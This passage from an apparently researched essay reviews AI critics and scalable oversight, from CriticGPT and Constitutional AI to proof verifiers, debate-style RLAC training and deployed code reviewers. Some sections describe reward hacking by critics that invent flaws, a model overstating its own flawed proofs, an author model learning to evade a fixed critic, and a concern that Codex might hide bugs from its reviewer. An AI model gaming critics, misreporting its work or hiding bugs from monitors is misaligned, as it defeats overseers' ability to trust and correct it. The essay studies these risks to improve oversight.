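McAleese and colleagues read some of the human critiques and found three main reasons for the lower catch rate, in order of importance: people made fewer comments, they lacked specialist knowledge (of a particular Python library, for example), and some bugs were very hard to spot.

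CriticGPT's advantage over human reviewers has as much to do with thoroughness as with ability. It quoted and criticised four passages on average, and a reviewer who stops after two has fewer chances to mention the planted bug. The researchers did not control for the number of comments, and they say that some people could surely outperform the models. The result is good evidence of how CriticGPT compares with the contractors who supply ratings for RLHF, but much weaker evidence of how it compares with an expert engineer.

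Familiarity with inserted bugs may have helped CriticGPT, but it cannot explain why ordinary ChatGPT, which had not been trained on them, also did better than the contractors.

### What the training was worth

The team estimated that getting the same gain from a larger model instead of critic training would take about 30 times as much pre-training compute, the computation a model uses while it learns to predict text. An estimate of this kind extends the trend in bug-catching as pre-training compute increases until it reaches the trained critic's level. To use invented numbers, if every tenfold increase in compute raises the catch rate by 10 percentage points, and training lifts a critic 15 points above the trend, matching that critic through scale alone would take 10^1.5, or about 32, times the compute.

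The figure of 30 assumes that the trend continues, and small changes in the trend's slope change it a lot. If a tenfold increase in compute added 15 points instead of 10, the same gain would equal only 10 times the compute. The figure is best taken as a rough indication that a fairly small amount of specialised data had a large effect.

The production version of ChatGPT had received far more data and compute than the research models, so the team also trained a version of ChatGPT for about as long as CriticGPT. Without the search procedure, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this version on detected bugs. However, it could be less comprehensive than the production ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to CriticGPT's smaller training budget and greater caution, which the search procedure partly offset.

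### Longer critiques find more and invent more

Critiques that catch more bugs also tend to invent more, partly because a critique with more claims is more likely both to name the bug that matters and to include a false claim. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others. A critique with two claims then contains at least one false claim 19% of the time, and a critique with five claims 41% of the time.

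Contractors recorded whether each critique contained at least one hallucinated bug, so longer critiques tend to score worse on this measure even if their individual claims are just as reliable. Human critiques contained far fewer hallucinations and nitpicks than the models' critiques, probably partly because they were shorter. CriticGPT produced substantially fewer of both than ChatGPT, but its developers still considered the rate quite high.

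One of the paper's examples shows what a reviewer is up against. In their security study, Perry and colleagues had also asked people to write a pair of functions that encrypt and decrypt a string. CriticGPT made two specific complaints about one participant's answer:

- The code imports a library under the name "Crypto", when the library's preferred name is "Cryptodome".
- The code throws away the authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient detect whether anyone has altered the message.

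The complaint about the tag is correct and serious. According to the paper's caption, at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but the caption doesn't identify which. It is probably the complaint about the name, because the standard PyCryptodome package does use "Crypto", and "Cryptodome" belongs to a separate version. A reviewer who had never used the library would find both complaints equally plausible. OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinations. In a debate, an opponent would have had a reason to correct the claim about the name.

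### People as a filter

In the team experiment, contractors had to correct CriticGPT's critiques. Each form opened with a critique already filled in, and the contractor could keep, delete or rewrite its comments and add new ones. Contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

With CriticGPT's help, people wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than they did alone. These critiques were not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer hallucinations and nitpicks. People working alone still invented the fewest problems. McAleese and colleagues conclude that the teams did better than the model could alone at any search setting, because their critiques contained fewer spurious claims than equally comprehensive ones from the model.

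Jain, Bridgers and colleagues describe the same result less favourably in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind study of AI help for human raters. They say CriticGPT did better than individual people but could not help the team exceed the AI's own performance. The two descriptions stress different measures. Adding a person to CriticGPT did not help find more problems, but it did remove some false ones. Contractors did not clearly prefer the teams' critiques to CriticGPT's. Their preference over unaided human critiques was 60.4% for teams and 62.8% for CriticGPT alone, a difference small enough to be chance.

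Whether the filter was worthwhile depends on how the critiques are used. If someone wants a list of possible bugs to investigate, CriticGPT's output alone may be enough. If a critique will lower an answer's score without further checks, removing a false claim may matter more than adding a true one.

### False alarms when bugs are rare

Every program in the two main test sets contained a known bug, so the tests could reveal false complaints about faulty code but not how often CriticGPT would report bugs in correct code. In practice, that false-alarm rate can matter more than the share of bugs it catches.

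In a hypothetical set of 1,000 functions, 20 have a serious bug. A critic reports the bug in 80% of the faulty functions and a nonexistent serious bug in 10% of the sound ones.

| | Functions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 20 | 16 |
| Sound | 980 | 98 |
| Total | 1,000 | 114 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are true. If half the functions had been faulty, the same critic, performing equally well, would have raised 400 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 89% would have been true. A reviewer who finds that six out of seven alarms are false will probably start to ignore them all.

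A later OpenAI project on code review, in which one of CriticGPT's developers took part, turned this concern into a formula. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, value a finding as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In the invented case, suppose that checking an alarm takes 10 minutes and a false one wastes another 5. Reporting the alarms is then worthwhile only if catching a real bug saves at least 102 minutes. Catching a serious security hole would easily save that much, but catching many smaller bugs would not. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

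### Looking again at "flawless" answers

One experiment used a large share of all the ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked "flawless". CriticGPT wrote one critique of each, without the search procedure. When the critique reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers marked "flawless".

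Most of these tasks did not involve code. CriticGPT had learned to criticise programs, but reviewers judged that it found hundreds of problems in other kinds of answer, which suggests that some of its skill carried over.

The 24% is the share of "flawless" answers flagged by CriticGPT that contained an error, not the share of all "flawless" answers. Reviewers never saw the unflagged ones. The 6% comes from answers that no critic had preselected, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reading a critique.

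Selection alone could produce the whole difference. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers marked "flawless", suppose any careful second rater would mark down 60. If CriticGPT flags 200 answers, including 48 of those 60, reviewers will mark down 24% of the flagged answers even without reading a critique. Some critiques probably also drew attention to errors that reviewers would have missed, and others may have led them to mark down good answers. To separate these effects, the team could have shown reviewers the critiques for only a random half of the flagged answers.

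Developers cannot pay people to recheck everything, so a critic that picks out answers to review can save a great deal of work. The researchers found that starting with the answers whose critiques got the highest reward-model scores raised the chance of finding a problem and reduced the rate of hallucinations. Still, in about three quarters of the flagged cases, the reviewer did not report a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially.

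### Whether more bugs found means better ratings

The paper's appendix describes a direct test of whether critiques help people choose the better of two answers. The team collected pairs of solutions to difficult competitive-programming problems, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed. Contractors read a critique of each solution and had 20 minutes to decide which was correct, without being able to run the code. The critiques did not help them significantly.

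The researchers suspected that the critic was outmatched. They had sampled many solutions from ChatGPT to find pairs that people could not easily tell apart, but they gave the critic only one attempt at each solution. The critic was also an early one and did not use search. The researchers thought the setting would become more informative as models improved.

As in the 2022 study of summaries, the evidence that critics help people find problems was much stronger than the evidence that they help people choose correctly.

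Even correct choices would be only a means to a better model. McAleese and colleagues say that an ideal evaluation would train one coding model on assisted ratings and another on unassisted ratings, then compare the two, but they considered this too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives some support to one part of that assumption, that cleaner ratings make better reward models. Adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs did not improve a reward model beyond its starting point, whereas adding pairs that had passed a process of human and model checks brought steady gains. But that project did not use a trained critic like CriticGPT, and its results concern reward models, not the assistants that developers would train with them.

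The assumption could fail if critics led raters to make consistent errors. For instance, if raters regularly accepted CriticGPT's complaint that the "/safedir" function opened files only for reading, training would favour functions that also let users write to files, which would make any escape from the directory more dangerous.

People may accept such complaints too readily. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which would defeat the purpose of having a human rater. Jain and colleagues found that people checking the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models relied too much on the assistant when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. In the cases where the assistant was least confident, showing raters only search results and quoted evidence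 helped them when the assistant was right without harming them when it was wrong. As raters gained practice, this help stopped being useful, and more leading kinds of help became harmful.

CriticGPT's comments resemble the leading kind, because each states a conclusion and argues for it. The problem may be less severe in code than in fact-checking, because a code reviewer can often run a test, as with the file in "/safedir_old". That advantage shrinks as programs grow. The answers in CriticGPT's training data averaged between 300 and 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 95% of the tampered ones were no longer than 660. CriticGPT could not handle several files at once or look around a larger codebase, so these results are weak evidence about the long programs that coding agents write.

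## Critiques used without a human reader, 2022 to 2026

CriticGPT wrote critiques for contractors, who could delete any comment they thought was wrong. Other researchers have given critiques back to a model, which uses them to revise an answer or learns from the scores that come with them. Removing the human reader makes it practical to repeat this hundreds of thousands of times during training. These methods then need another safeguard against false critiques, and they differ mainly in which one they use.

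### Revising an answer from a critique

The 2022 summary model could also revise summaries, and Saunders and colleagues compared two methods. In one, the model wrote several critiques of a summary, kept the one with the highest helpfulness score, and rewrote the summary to address it. In the other, it rewrote the summary without a critique. Either way, it kept the original summary if its own critiqueability score favoured it.

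Revising from a critique and revising directly both improved the larger models' summaries but did little or nothing for the smaller models'. Revising from a critique seemed to work better, but only if the model chose the best of several critiques, which takes extra computation that it could instead use for more revisions. When the model wrote eight direct revisions and kept the one with the best critiqueability score, the results were at least as good, though noisy. Writing eight new summaries and keeping the best also worked about as well as using critiques. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from choosing among many attempts rather than from the content of the critiques.

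Later in 2022, the AI company Anthropic made critiques part of a training method. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would also help with harmful requests. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model then gets a fixed instruction to identify what is harmful about its reply, and it writes that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. After a second instruction to remove the harmful content, it writes a new reply that advises against the idea.

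The model went through four such rounds for each of about 183,000 prompts. Each round used a principle chosen at random from the 16 in a written "constitution". The team used the critiques only to produce revised replies, and then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on those replies.

Nobody checked whether a critique was true before the model acted on it. Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model and found that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although the revised replies were generally less harmful. They also tried asking for revisions without critiques. Critiques made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models. The team kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

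A large model can usually recognise a harmful reply once it is told to remove the harm, so a critique should matter more when the flaw is harder to see. In the second stage of Constitutional AI, a model picks the less harmful of two replies according to a principle, without needing a separate critique. Constitutional AI uses the first objection from debate, but it has no judge to reject that objection and no author with a reason to dispute it.

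### Correction without new information

Mathematics is a harder test, because a wrong solution can look much like a right one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. They also repeated the procedure with an answer key that stopped the revisions as soon as the model was right. These are the percentages of correct answers:

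| Model and test | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Huang and colleagues found that some earlier reports of successful self-correction had depended on answer keys. The key kept models from changing right answers to wrong ones, which was a risk without it because models often could not tell which of their answers were wrong. The common-sense questions were multiple choice, and the wrong options often looked relevant, so asking GPT-3.5 to look for problems could make it switch answers.

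Other reported gains disappeared when the methods being compared used the same number of responses. When three copies of GPT-3.5 read and discussed each other's answers for two rounds, they got 83.0% of the school mathematics problems right, using nine responses per problem. A majority vote among nine independent responses got 88.2%. As with the summaries, critiques had to be judged against other uses of the same computation.

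There is also a purely arithmetical reason why strong models find it hard to gain from revision. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

(1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate

where a is the accuracy of the first answers, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. At GPT-4's 95.5%, a model that repairs half its mistakes still loses accuracy if it spoils more than about 2.4% of its right answers.

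Since 2023, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, often by rewarding them for correct final answers. Such a model may correct a mistake in its reasoning before it answers. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* tested this in 2025 by planting errors in models' reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, recovered much better than the others. Success rates fell by an average of 78.1% for the other models below 30 billion parameters and 41.7% for those above. But reasoning models do not always recover. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a wrong first step was associated with a 40% drop in accuracy.

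Revising an answer in a separate second pass still has mixed results. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, including some trained to reason, on three tests. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. On the mathematics test, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs corrected 130 wrong answers and spoiled 44 correct ones. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, another reasoning model, corrected 27 and spoiled 31. However, it reached its limit on reasoning length in nearly half its first attempts, so these counts are weak evidence of how it would perform with a higher limit.

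The unqualified claim in the 2023 paper's title is therefore out of date, but the paper's warning about outside information has held up fairly well. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that self-correction works when reliable external feedback is available, or after fine-tuning on plenty of data. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that gains were most consistent on tasks where answers are easy to verify, and were sometimes small for stronger models.

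### Learning to criticise from known answers

A critic can also use outside information during training and then work without it. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, SCRIT, applied to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. This open-weight model tended to approve wrong solutions to mathematics problems when asked to criticise them.

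To avoid this, SCRIT first shows the model a correct reference solution to the same problem. The model works out the main ideas, goes through the solution being critiqued step by step until it finds an error, and writes a corrected version. The same model then checks the correction without seeing the reference solution. The critique goes into the training data only if this check finds no errors. About half of 665,000 critiques passed, from 92% for school problems to 27% for olympiad problems. Finally, the model learns to write these critiques without the reference solution, so that it can criticise answers to new problems.

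SCRIT keeps debate's step of judging critiques, but it has no opponent and no reward for winning. It judges a critique indirectly, by checking whether the critique leads to a sound solution. This test is not strict, because the model sees a correct solution when it writes the correction, so it could misdescribe the error and still produce a correction that passes. The checker is also the same model that had approved wrong solutions too readily. The check still improved the data, since removing it in a smaller experiment lowered the score for locating errors from 40.2 to 37.2.

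Training raised the share of critiques that led to a correct answer from 39.7% to 50.0% when the solutions were deliberately wrong. On Qwen's own solutions, the share rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%. This could be because the critic misses the same errors as the model that wrote the solutions, but there was also less room for improvement, since even OpenAI's o1-mini, a stronger critic, reached only 65.8% on them.

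Tang and colleagues also tried a version of CriticGPT's tampering in which the model inserted the bugs itself. With more training data, this critic's average on the three tests fell to 49.0%, while SCRIT's rose to 58.3%. The inserted bugs were mostly simple, repetitive arithmetic mistakes or mixed-up variables. CriticGPT's developers had proposed having models insert bugs instead of contractors, and this result suggests that they would first need to train the models to insert subtler ones.

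### Checking that a reported flaw exists

Mathematical proofs have no final answer for a program to check, and a proof can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a critic of proofs at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The critic, which they call a verifier, lists the problems in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. At first, a correctly formatted critique earned

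1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the critic's score and s is the score from a mathematician. This reward has an obvious loophole. If a proof deserves 0 because of a gap in its seventh line, a critic that invents a gap in the third line and gives it 0 earns full marks.

To close the loophole, the team trained a second model, a meta-verifier, on critiques that mathematicians had rated. It checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. The team then multiplied the critic's old reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so the critic no longer benefited from inventing gaps. On held-out proofs, the average rating of its critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. The same meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these ratings, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

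In debate terms, the meta-verifier is a judge of critiques, and its written account of their flaws also serves partly as a rebuttal. But its training rewards it for agreeing with mathematicians, not for defending the proof. The critic, like an assistant in recursive reward modeling, can also receive full reward for correctly saying that a proof is sound.

The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. When Shao and colleagues simply asked for a proof and an assessment together, the model tended to call its proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded a correctly formatted answer with

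0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the critic's score for the proof, s′ is the author's own score, and m is the rating of its self-assessment. With m at its maximum of 1, the incentives are as follows:

| Critic's score for the proof | Author's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model gets little reward for a bad proof, but it gets more if it admits the proof is bad than if it claims the proof is good. It gets the most reward by finding and fixing the flaws before submitting the proof.

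As the proofs got better, people needed more time to label them, so the team automated the labelling too. The critic analyses each proof several times, and the meta-verifier votes on whether to confirm each analysis that reports a problem. If it confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases are discarded or sent to human experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

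For the hardest problems, the finished model kept revising a pool of proofs until one passed 64 checks in a row or the model ran out of attempts. Mathematicians who marked the proofs judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Their marks are much better evidence than the critic's own scores, because the marks were not used to choose the proofs.

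The rule for accepting a proof is the same as in two-step debate. If the critic has a 10% chance of noticing an error each time, 64 independent checks will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But repetition does not help with an error that the critic never recognises, as was also true of the olympiad system that required five passes in a row. Automatic labelling then treats the flawed proof as an example of a perfect one.

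### A critic rewarded for winning

*RLAC* (2025) comes closest to two-step debate as Irving and colleagues described it. One model writes an answer, and a second model, the critic, names the one requirement the answer is most likely to fail. An external validator checks only that requirement. For a short biography, the critic picks a suspicious fact and the validator looks it up in Wikipedia. For a program, the critic proposes a test. If the answer fails, the critic gets 1 and the writer gets 0, and if it passes, the scores are reversed.

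The mathematics follows from what it means for an answer to be correct. Let R(x, c) be 1 if answer x meets requirement c, and 0 if it does not. An answer that meets every requirement has a minimum R of 1, and a single failure brings the minimum down to 0. A perfect critic would always find a failure if there was one, so nobody would need to check the other requirements. Training therefore looks for

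max over authors, min over critics, of the average R(x, c)

This is a version of the formula for two-step debate, ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), with the validator as H.

In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model writing eight-sentence biographies, *RLAC* raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. For code, *RLAC* raised one starting model's average score across several benchmarks only from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for a method that ran all the available tests. *RLAC* needed about 192,000 test runs, while the other method needed 7.86 million. These counts leave out the compute used to train and run the critic.

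The experiments with a frozen critic are more informative for debate. When only the author kept learning, the share of the critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, but it stayed above 39% when the critic learned too. In the biographies, a frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts than a learning one (82.5% against 81.7%, with a smaller model), partly because the author stated fewer facts. The average number of correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8 with the frozen critic, and rose to 21.6 with the learning one.

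So an author can learn to avoid a particular critic's objections without becoming much better at the task, unless the critic keeps learning too, as it would in self-play. *RLAC* also shows that successful training depends on the judge. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, training made the biographies slightly less accurate.

Two studies from 2026 try to do without such a validator. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains critics for tasks with no answer to check. A critique earns a reward only if it identifies a real weakness, the author acts on it, and that aspect of the answer improves. The author and critic take turns learning, as in *RLAC*, but both gain from a better answer, so the critic is more like a good editor than an opponent. The method leaves open the old problem of deciding whether a weakness is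 real when neither a program nor an answer key can settle it.

*Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trains critics to judge ideas for machine-learning systems, so that developers can run fewer of the expensive experiments needed to test them. In one experiment, a frozen critic supplied the entire reward for a second model, with no experimental results to correct it. That second model still improved, most clearly on generating graphs. But training lasted at most 160 steps, and *RLAC* suggests that a frozen critic will become less reliable as the other model learns what the critic scores highly.

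### When the author and critic make the same mistakes

All these methods need the critic to detect errors that the author missed. This was already a difficulty in the 2022 study, where one model wrote and criticised the same summaries. Different models may also share gaps in their knowledge if they were trained on similar text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often models make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even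 when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Two models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than chance, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and a mistake in the answer key would make two correct models look as if they shared an error. But the pattern also affected judging. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge gave too much credit to models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted mistakes it would also have made.

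Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured what this means for a panel of judges. The errors of their ten model judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for equally correlated judges gives nearly the same result:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With the same correlation ρ, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

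The same correlation would also weaken a single critic. Suppose the author is wrong on 20% of questions and the critic misjudges 20%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. With a correlation of 0.21, the figure is

0.2² + 0.21 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 7.4%

The critic would then catch 63% of the author's errors instead of 80%. That is a serious loss, but the critic would still be useful.

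Using a different kind of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built for making decisions, and found that the two kinds made correlated errors too. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with more effort. Some of these may not have been errors, since the human raters who supplied the reference answers sometimes disagreed.

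A more hopeful reply is that models often miss their own errors even when they know enough to correct them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) put identical errors either in a model's own answer or in a message from someone else. Models that could correct the error in the message often failed to correct it in their own answer. The paper's measure of this difference, the "blind spot", averaged 64.5%. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error led some models to correct it. Most of these models had no reasoning training, and models without it rarely see examples of a writer correcting a mistake.

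*RiddleBench* (2025) found something similar in QwQ 32B, a reasoning model. QwQ judged flawed reasoning correctly 44.1% of the time when another model had written it, but only 17.3% of the time when it was QwQ's own. This comparison is less clean, because a model's own mistakes tend to come from puzzles it finds difficult, while it may be able to solve many of the puzzles another model got wrong.

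If the problem lies partly in how the work is presented to the model, an easy remedy is to have a copy of the model review it in a new session, as if someone else had written it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this but does not measure whether the blind spot goes away. A new session cannot supply knowledge the model never had. For that, the critic needs a test result, a reference solution or some other source of information free of the model's mistakes.

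Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find which mistakes the judges share, then choosing a voting method that accounts for them. This should work for ordinary tasks, but somebody has to know the right answers to the examples.

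## Critics in rating work and code review, 2024 to 2026

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it said it was "beginning the work to integrate CriticGPT‑like models into our RLHF labeling pipeline." CriticGPT's developers had not tested whether ratings made with a critic's help led to a better model.

OpenAI's later statements leave it unclear how far this went. On an undated page, *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company writes that it has "demonstrated" that critiques help people notice flaws, "for example when training a next-generation model using RLHF". This could mean that critics helped produce the training data for a released model, or it could refer only to the published experiments. OpenAI is more definite about moderation, writing on the same page that it already uses GPT-4 to develop content policy and make moderation decisions. In neither statement does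 OpenAI say which models learned from assisted ratings, how many ratings involved a critic, or whether the results were better.

Google DeepMind's public record is similar. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two designs as worth pursuing: showing critiques to raters, and dividing the rating work between people and models. Jain and colleagues tested both with workers recruited online and consider their findings ready to use for checking the accuracy of language models, but they do not report that Gemini's raters work this way. Companies publish little about rating work, so critics may well be routine in it by now, but the evidence so far is a statement of intent and an ambiguous sentence. Companies have published much more about critics that review code for programmers.

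### OpenAI's code reviewer

Programmers who share a codebase usually propose each change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on before somebody merges it. In December 2025, Maja Trębacz and colleagues described an automated pull-request reviewer that OpenAI had trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT, which the team names as an influence. Another team member, Sam Arnesen, may be the Sam Arnesen who co-wrote the 2024 paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

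CriticGPT was given a question and a single block of code, while the new reviewer can search the whole repository and run the code. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5, given only the changed lines, made many important comments but also raised many false alarms. With repository access and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Specialised training improved it further, mainly by making its comments less likely to be wrong or unimportant. The team does not describe the data or reward it used for this training.

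The team gave up some recall for precision because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Users can change the balance with instructions, from reporting only the most critical bugs to listing everything the model can find. The automatic checks that OpenAI uses to train its coding models have the opposite priority. They can be over-sensitive because no programmer has to read the false alarms, and they can use extra information about the task instead of guessing what the programmer wanted. CriticGPT's developers had not known which balance would be best for training. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that one critic should not do both jobs, partly because a model trained with an over-sensitive checker might write overcautious code.

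By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every pull request inside the company. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of reactions to comments were positive. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people.

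These figures show that programmers find the tool useful, but are only a rough measure of its precision. An author may ignore a correct comment about a small problem, or accept a wrong one because Codex offers to make the change. The figures also don't cover the bugs that the reviewer missed. That matters because the same model writes and reviews much of the code, and OpenAI wants to know whether it is learning to avoid its own checks. The team takes the similar rates for human and Codex code as a sign that it is not. But if Codex learned to hide half of its bugs from the reviewer, the reviewer would comment less often, and authors could still accept 46% of its comments. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure this.

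They also tested how much computation reviewing needs. Using a small fraction of the tokens that Codex had spent writing the code, the reviewer still found a large share of the serious bugs in a test set. This supports the old assumption that checking work takes less computation than producing it. However, as the reviewer's token limit fell, its performance dropped faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The test set also contained only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it could not include types of bugs that these models never detect.

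A related assumption is that people can check a critique more easily than the original answer. In a November 2025 talk, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers hired to evaluate the reviewer had difficulty judging comments on other people's code. More than once, she had thought a comment on her own work was wrong, then found after an hour that Codex was right. That may still be faster than finding the bug unaided, but few reviewers will spend an hour on a comment that looks wrong.

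### Anthropic's team of reviewers

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, describes a more expensive system. Several agents look for bugs in a pull request in parallel, check the bugs they report to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25. The checking step partly resembles a rebuttal in debate, since it can reject a false complaint before any person reads it. Anthropic does not explain how the agents check bugs or what they were trained on.

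Anthropic reports that the system found problems in 84% of the company's own pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 problems each, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. In one case, a one-line change looked routine but would have broken a live service's login system. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. In another, the agents found that an old bug in code next to the changed lines was silently wiping stored encryption keys.

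Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but they may not have checked every finding, and an engineer who ignores a doubtful one may not bother to mark it. The figure is therefore not comparable with OpenAI's 52.7%, which counts every ignored comment against the reviewer. Anthropic also says the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Since the agents write such comments themselves, the increase is not evidence that people were reading the code more closely.

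InfoQ (2026) reported that developers generally welcomed the system, although some doubted that its price and speed would suit teams with many pull requests. An AI researcher also complained that the announcement lacked technical detail. No independent test supports the company's figures or OpenAI's.

### More code than people can review

Anthropic introduced its reviewer after code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year, which made human review a bottleneck. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence about this bottleneck in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. Its chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI, and by April 2026 developers were writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

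| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer's load doubled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the earlier percentages describe early 2025, the number that received a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose much faster, from 11 to 99.

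AI probably did not cause all of the growth in output. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month, and their main estimate was that using AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The effect is likely to be smaller elsewhere, because the company had many new repositories and did not limit spending on AI tools.

The study found no sudden drop in quality. Developers undid merged changes no more often than before, and AI-written changes were not especially likely to be followed by bug fixes from the same author. Both measures are crude, because a security hole like the one in the "/safedir" function could go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out such harm. They have much stronger evidence that human attention per change fell than that the decline was harmless.

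Open-source projects show a more mixed pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The median gap in review rate between these and AI-assisted pull requests was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that it depends largely on who uses AI. Among people the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently because they run many agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their work was already reviewed less than most in early 2024, before such tools were in use, when the rate was about 50%.

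*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got their AI-assisted work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed for human-only work.

### When AI help makes people more accurate

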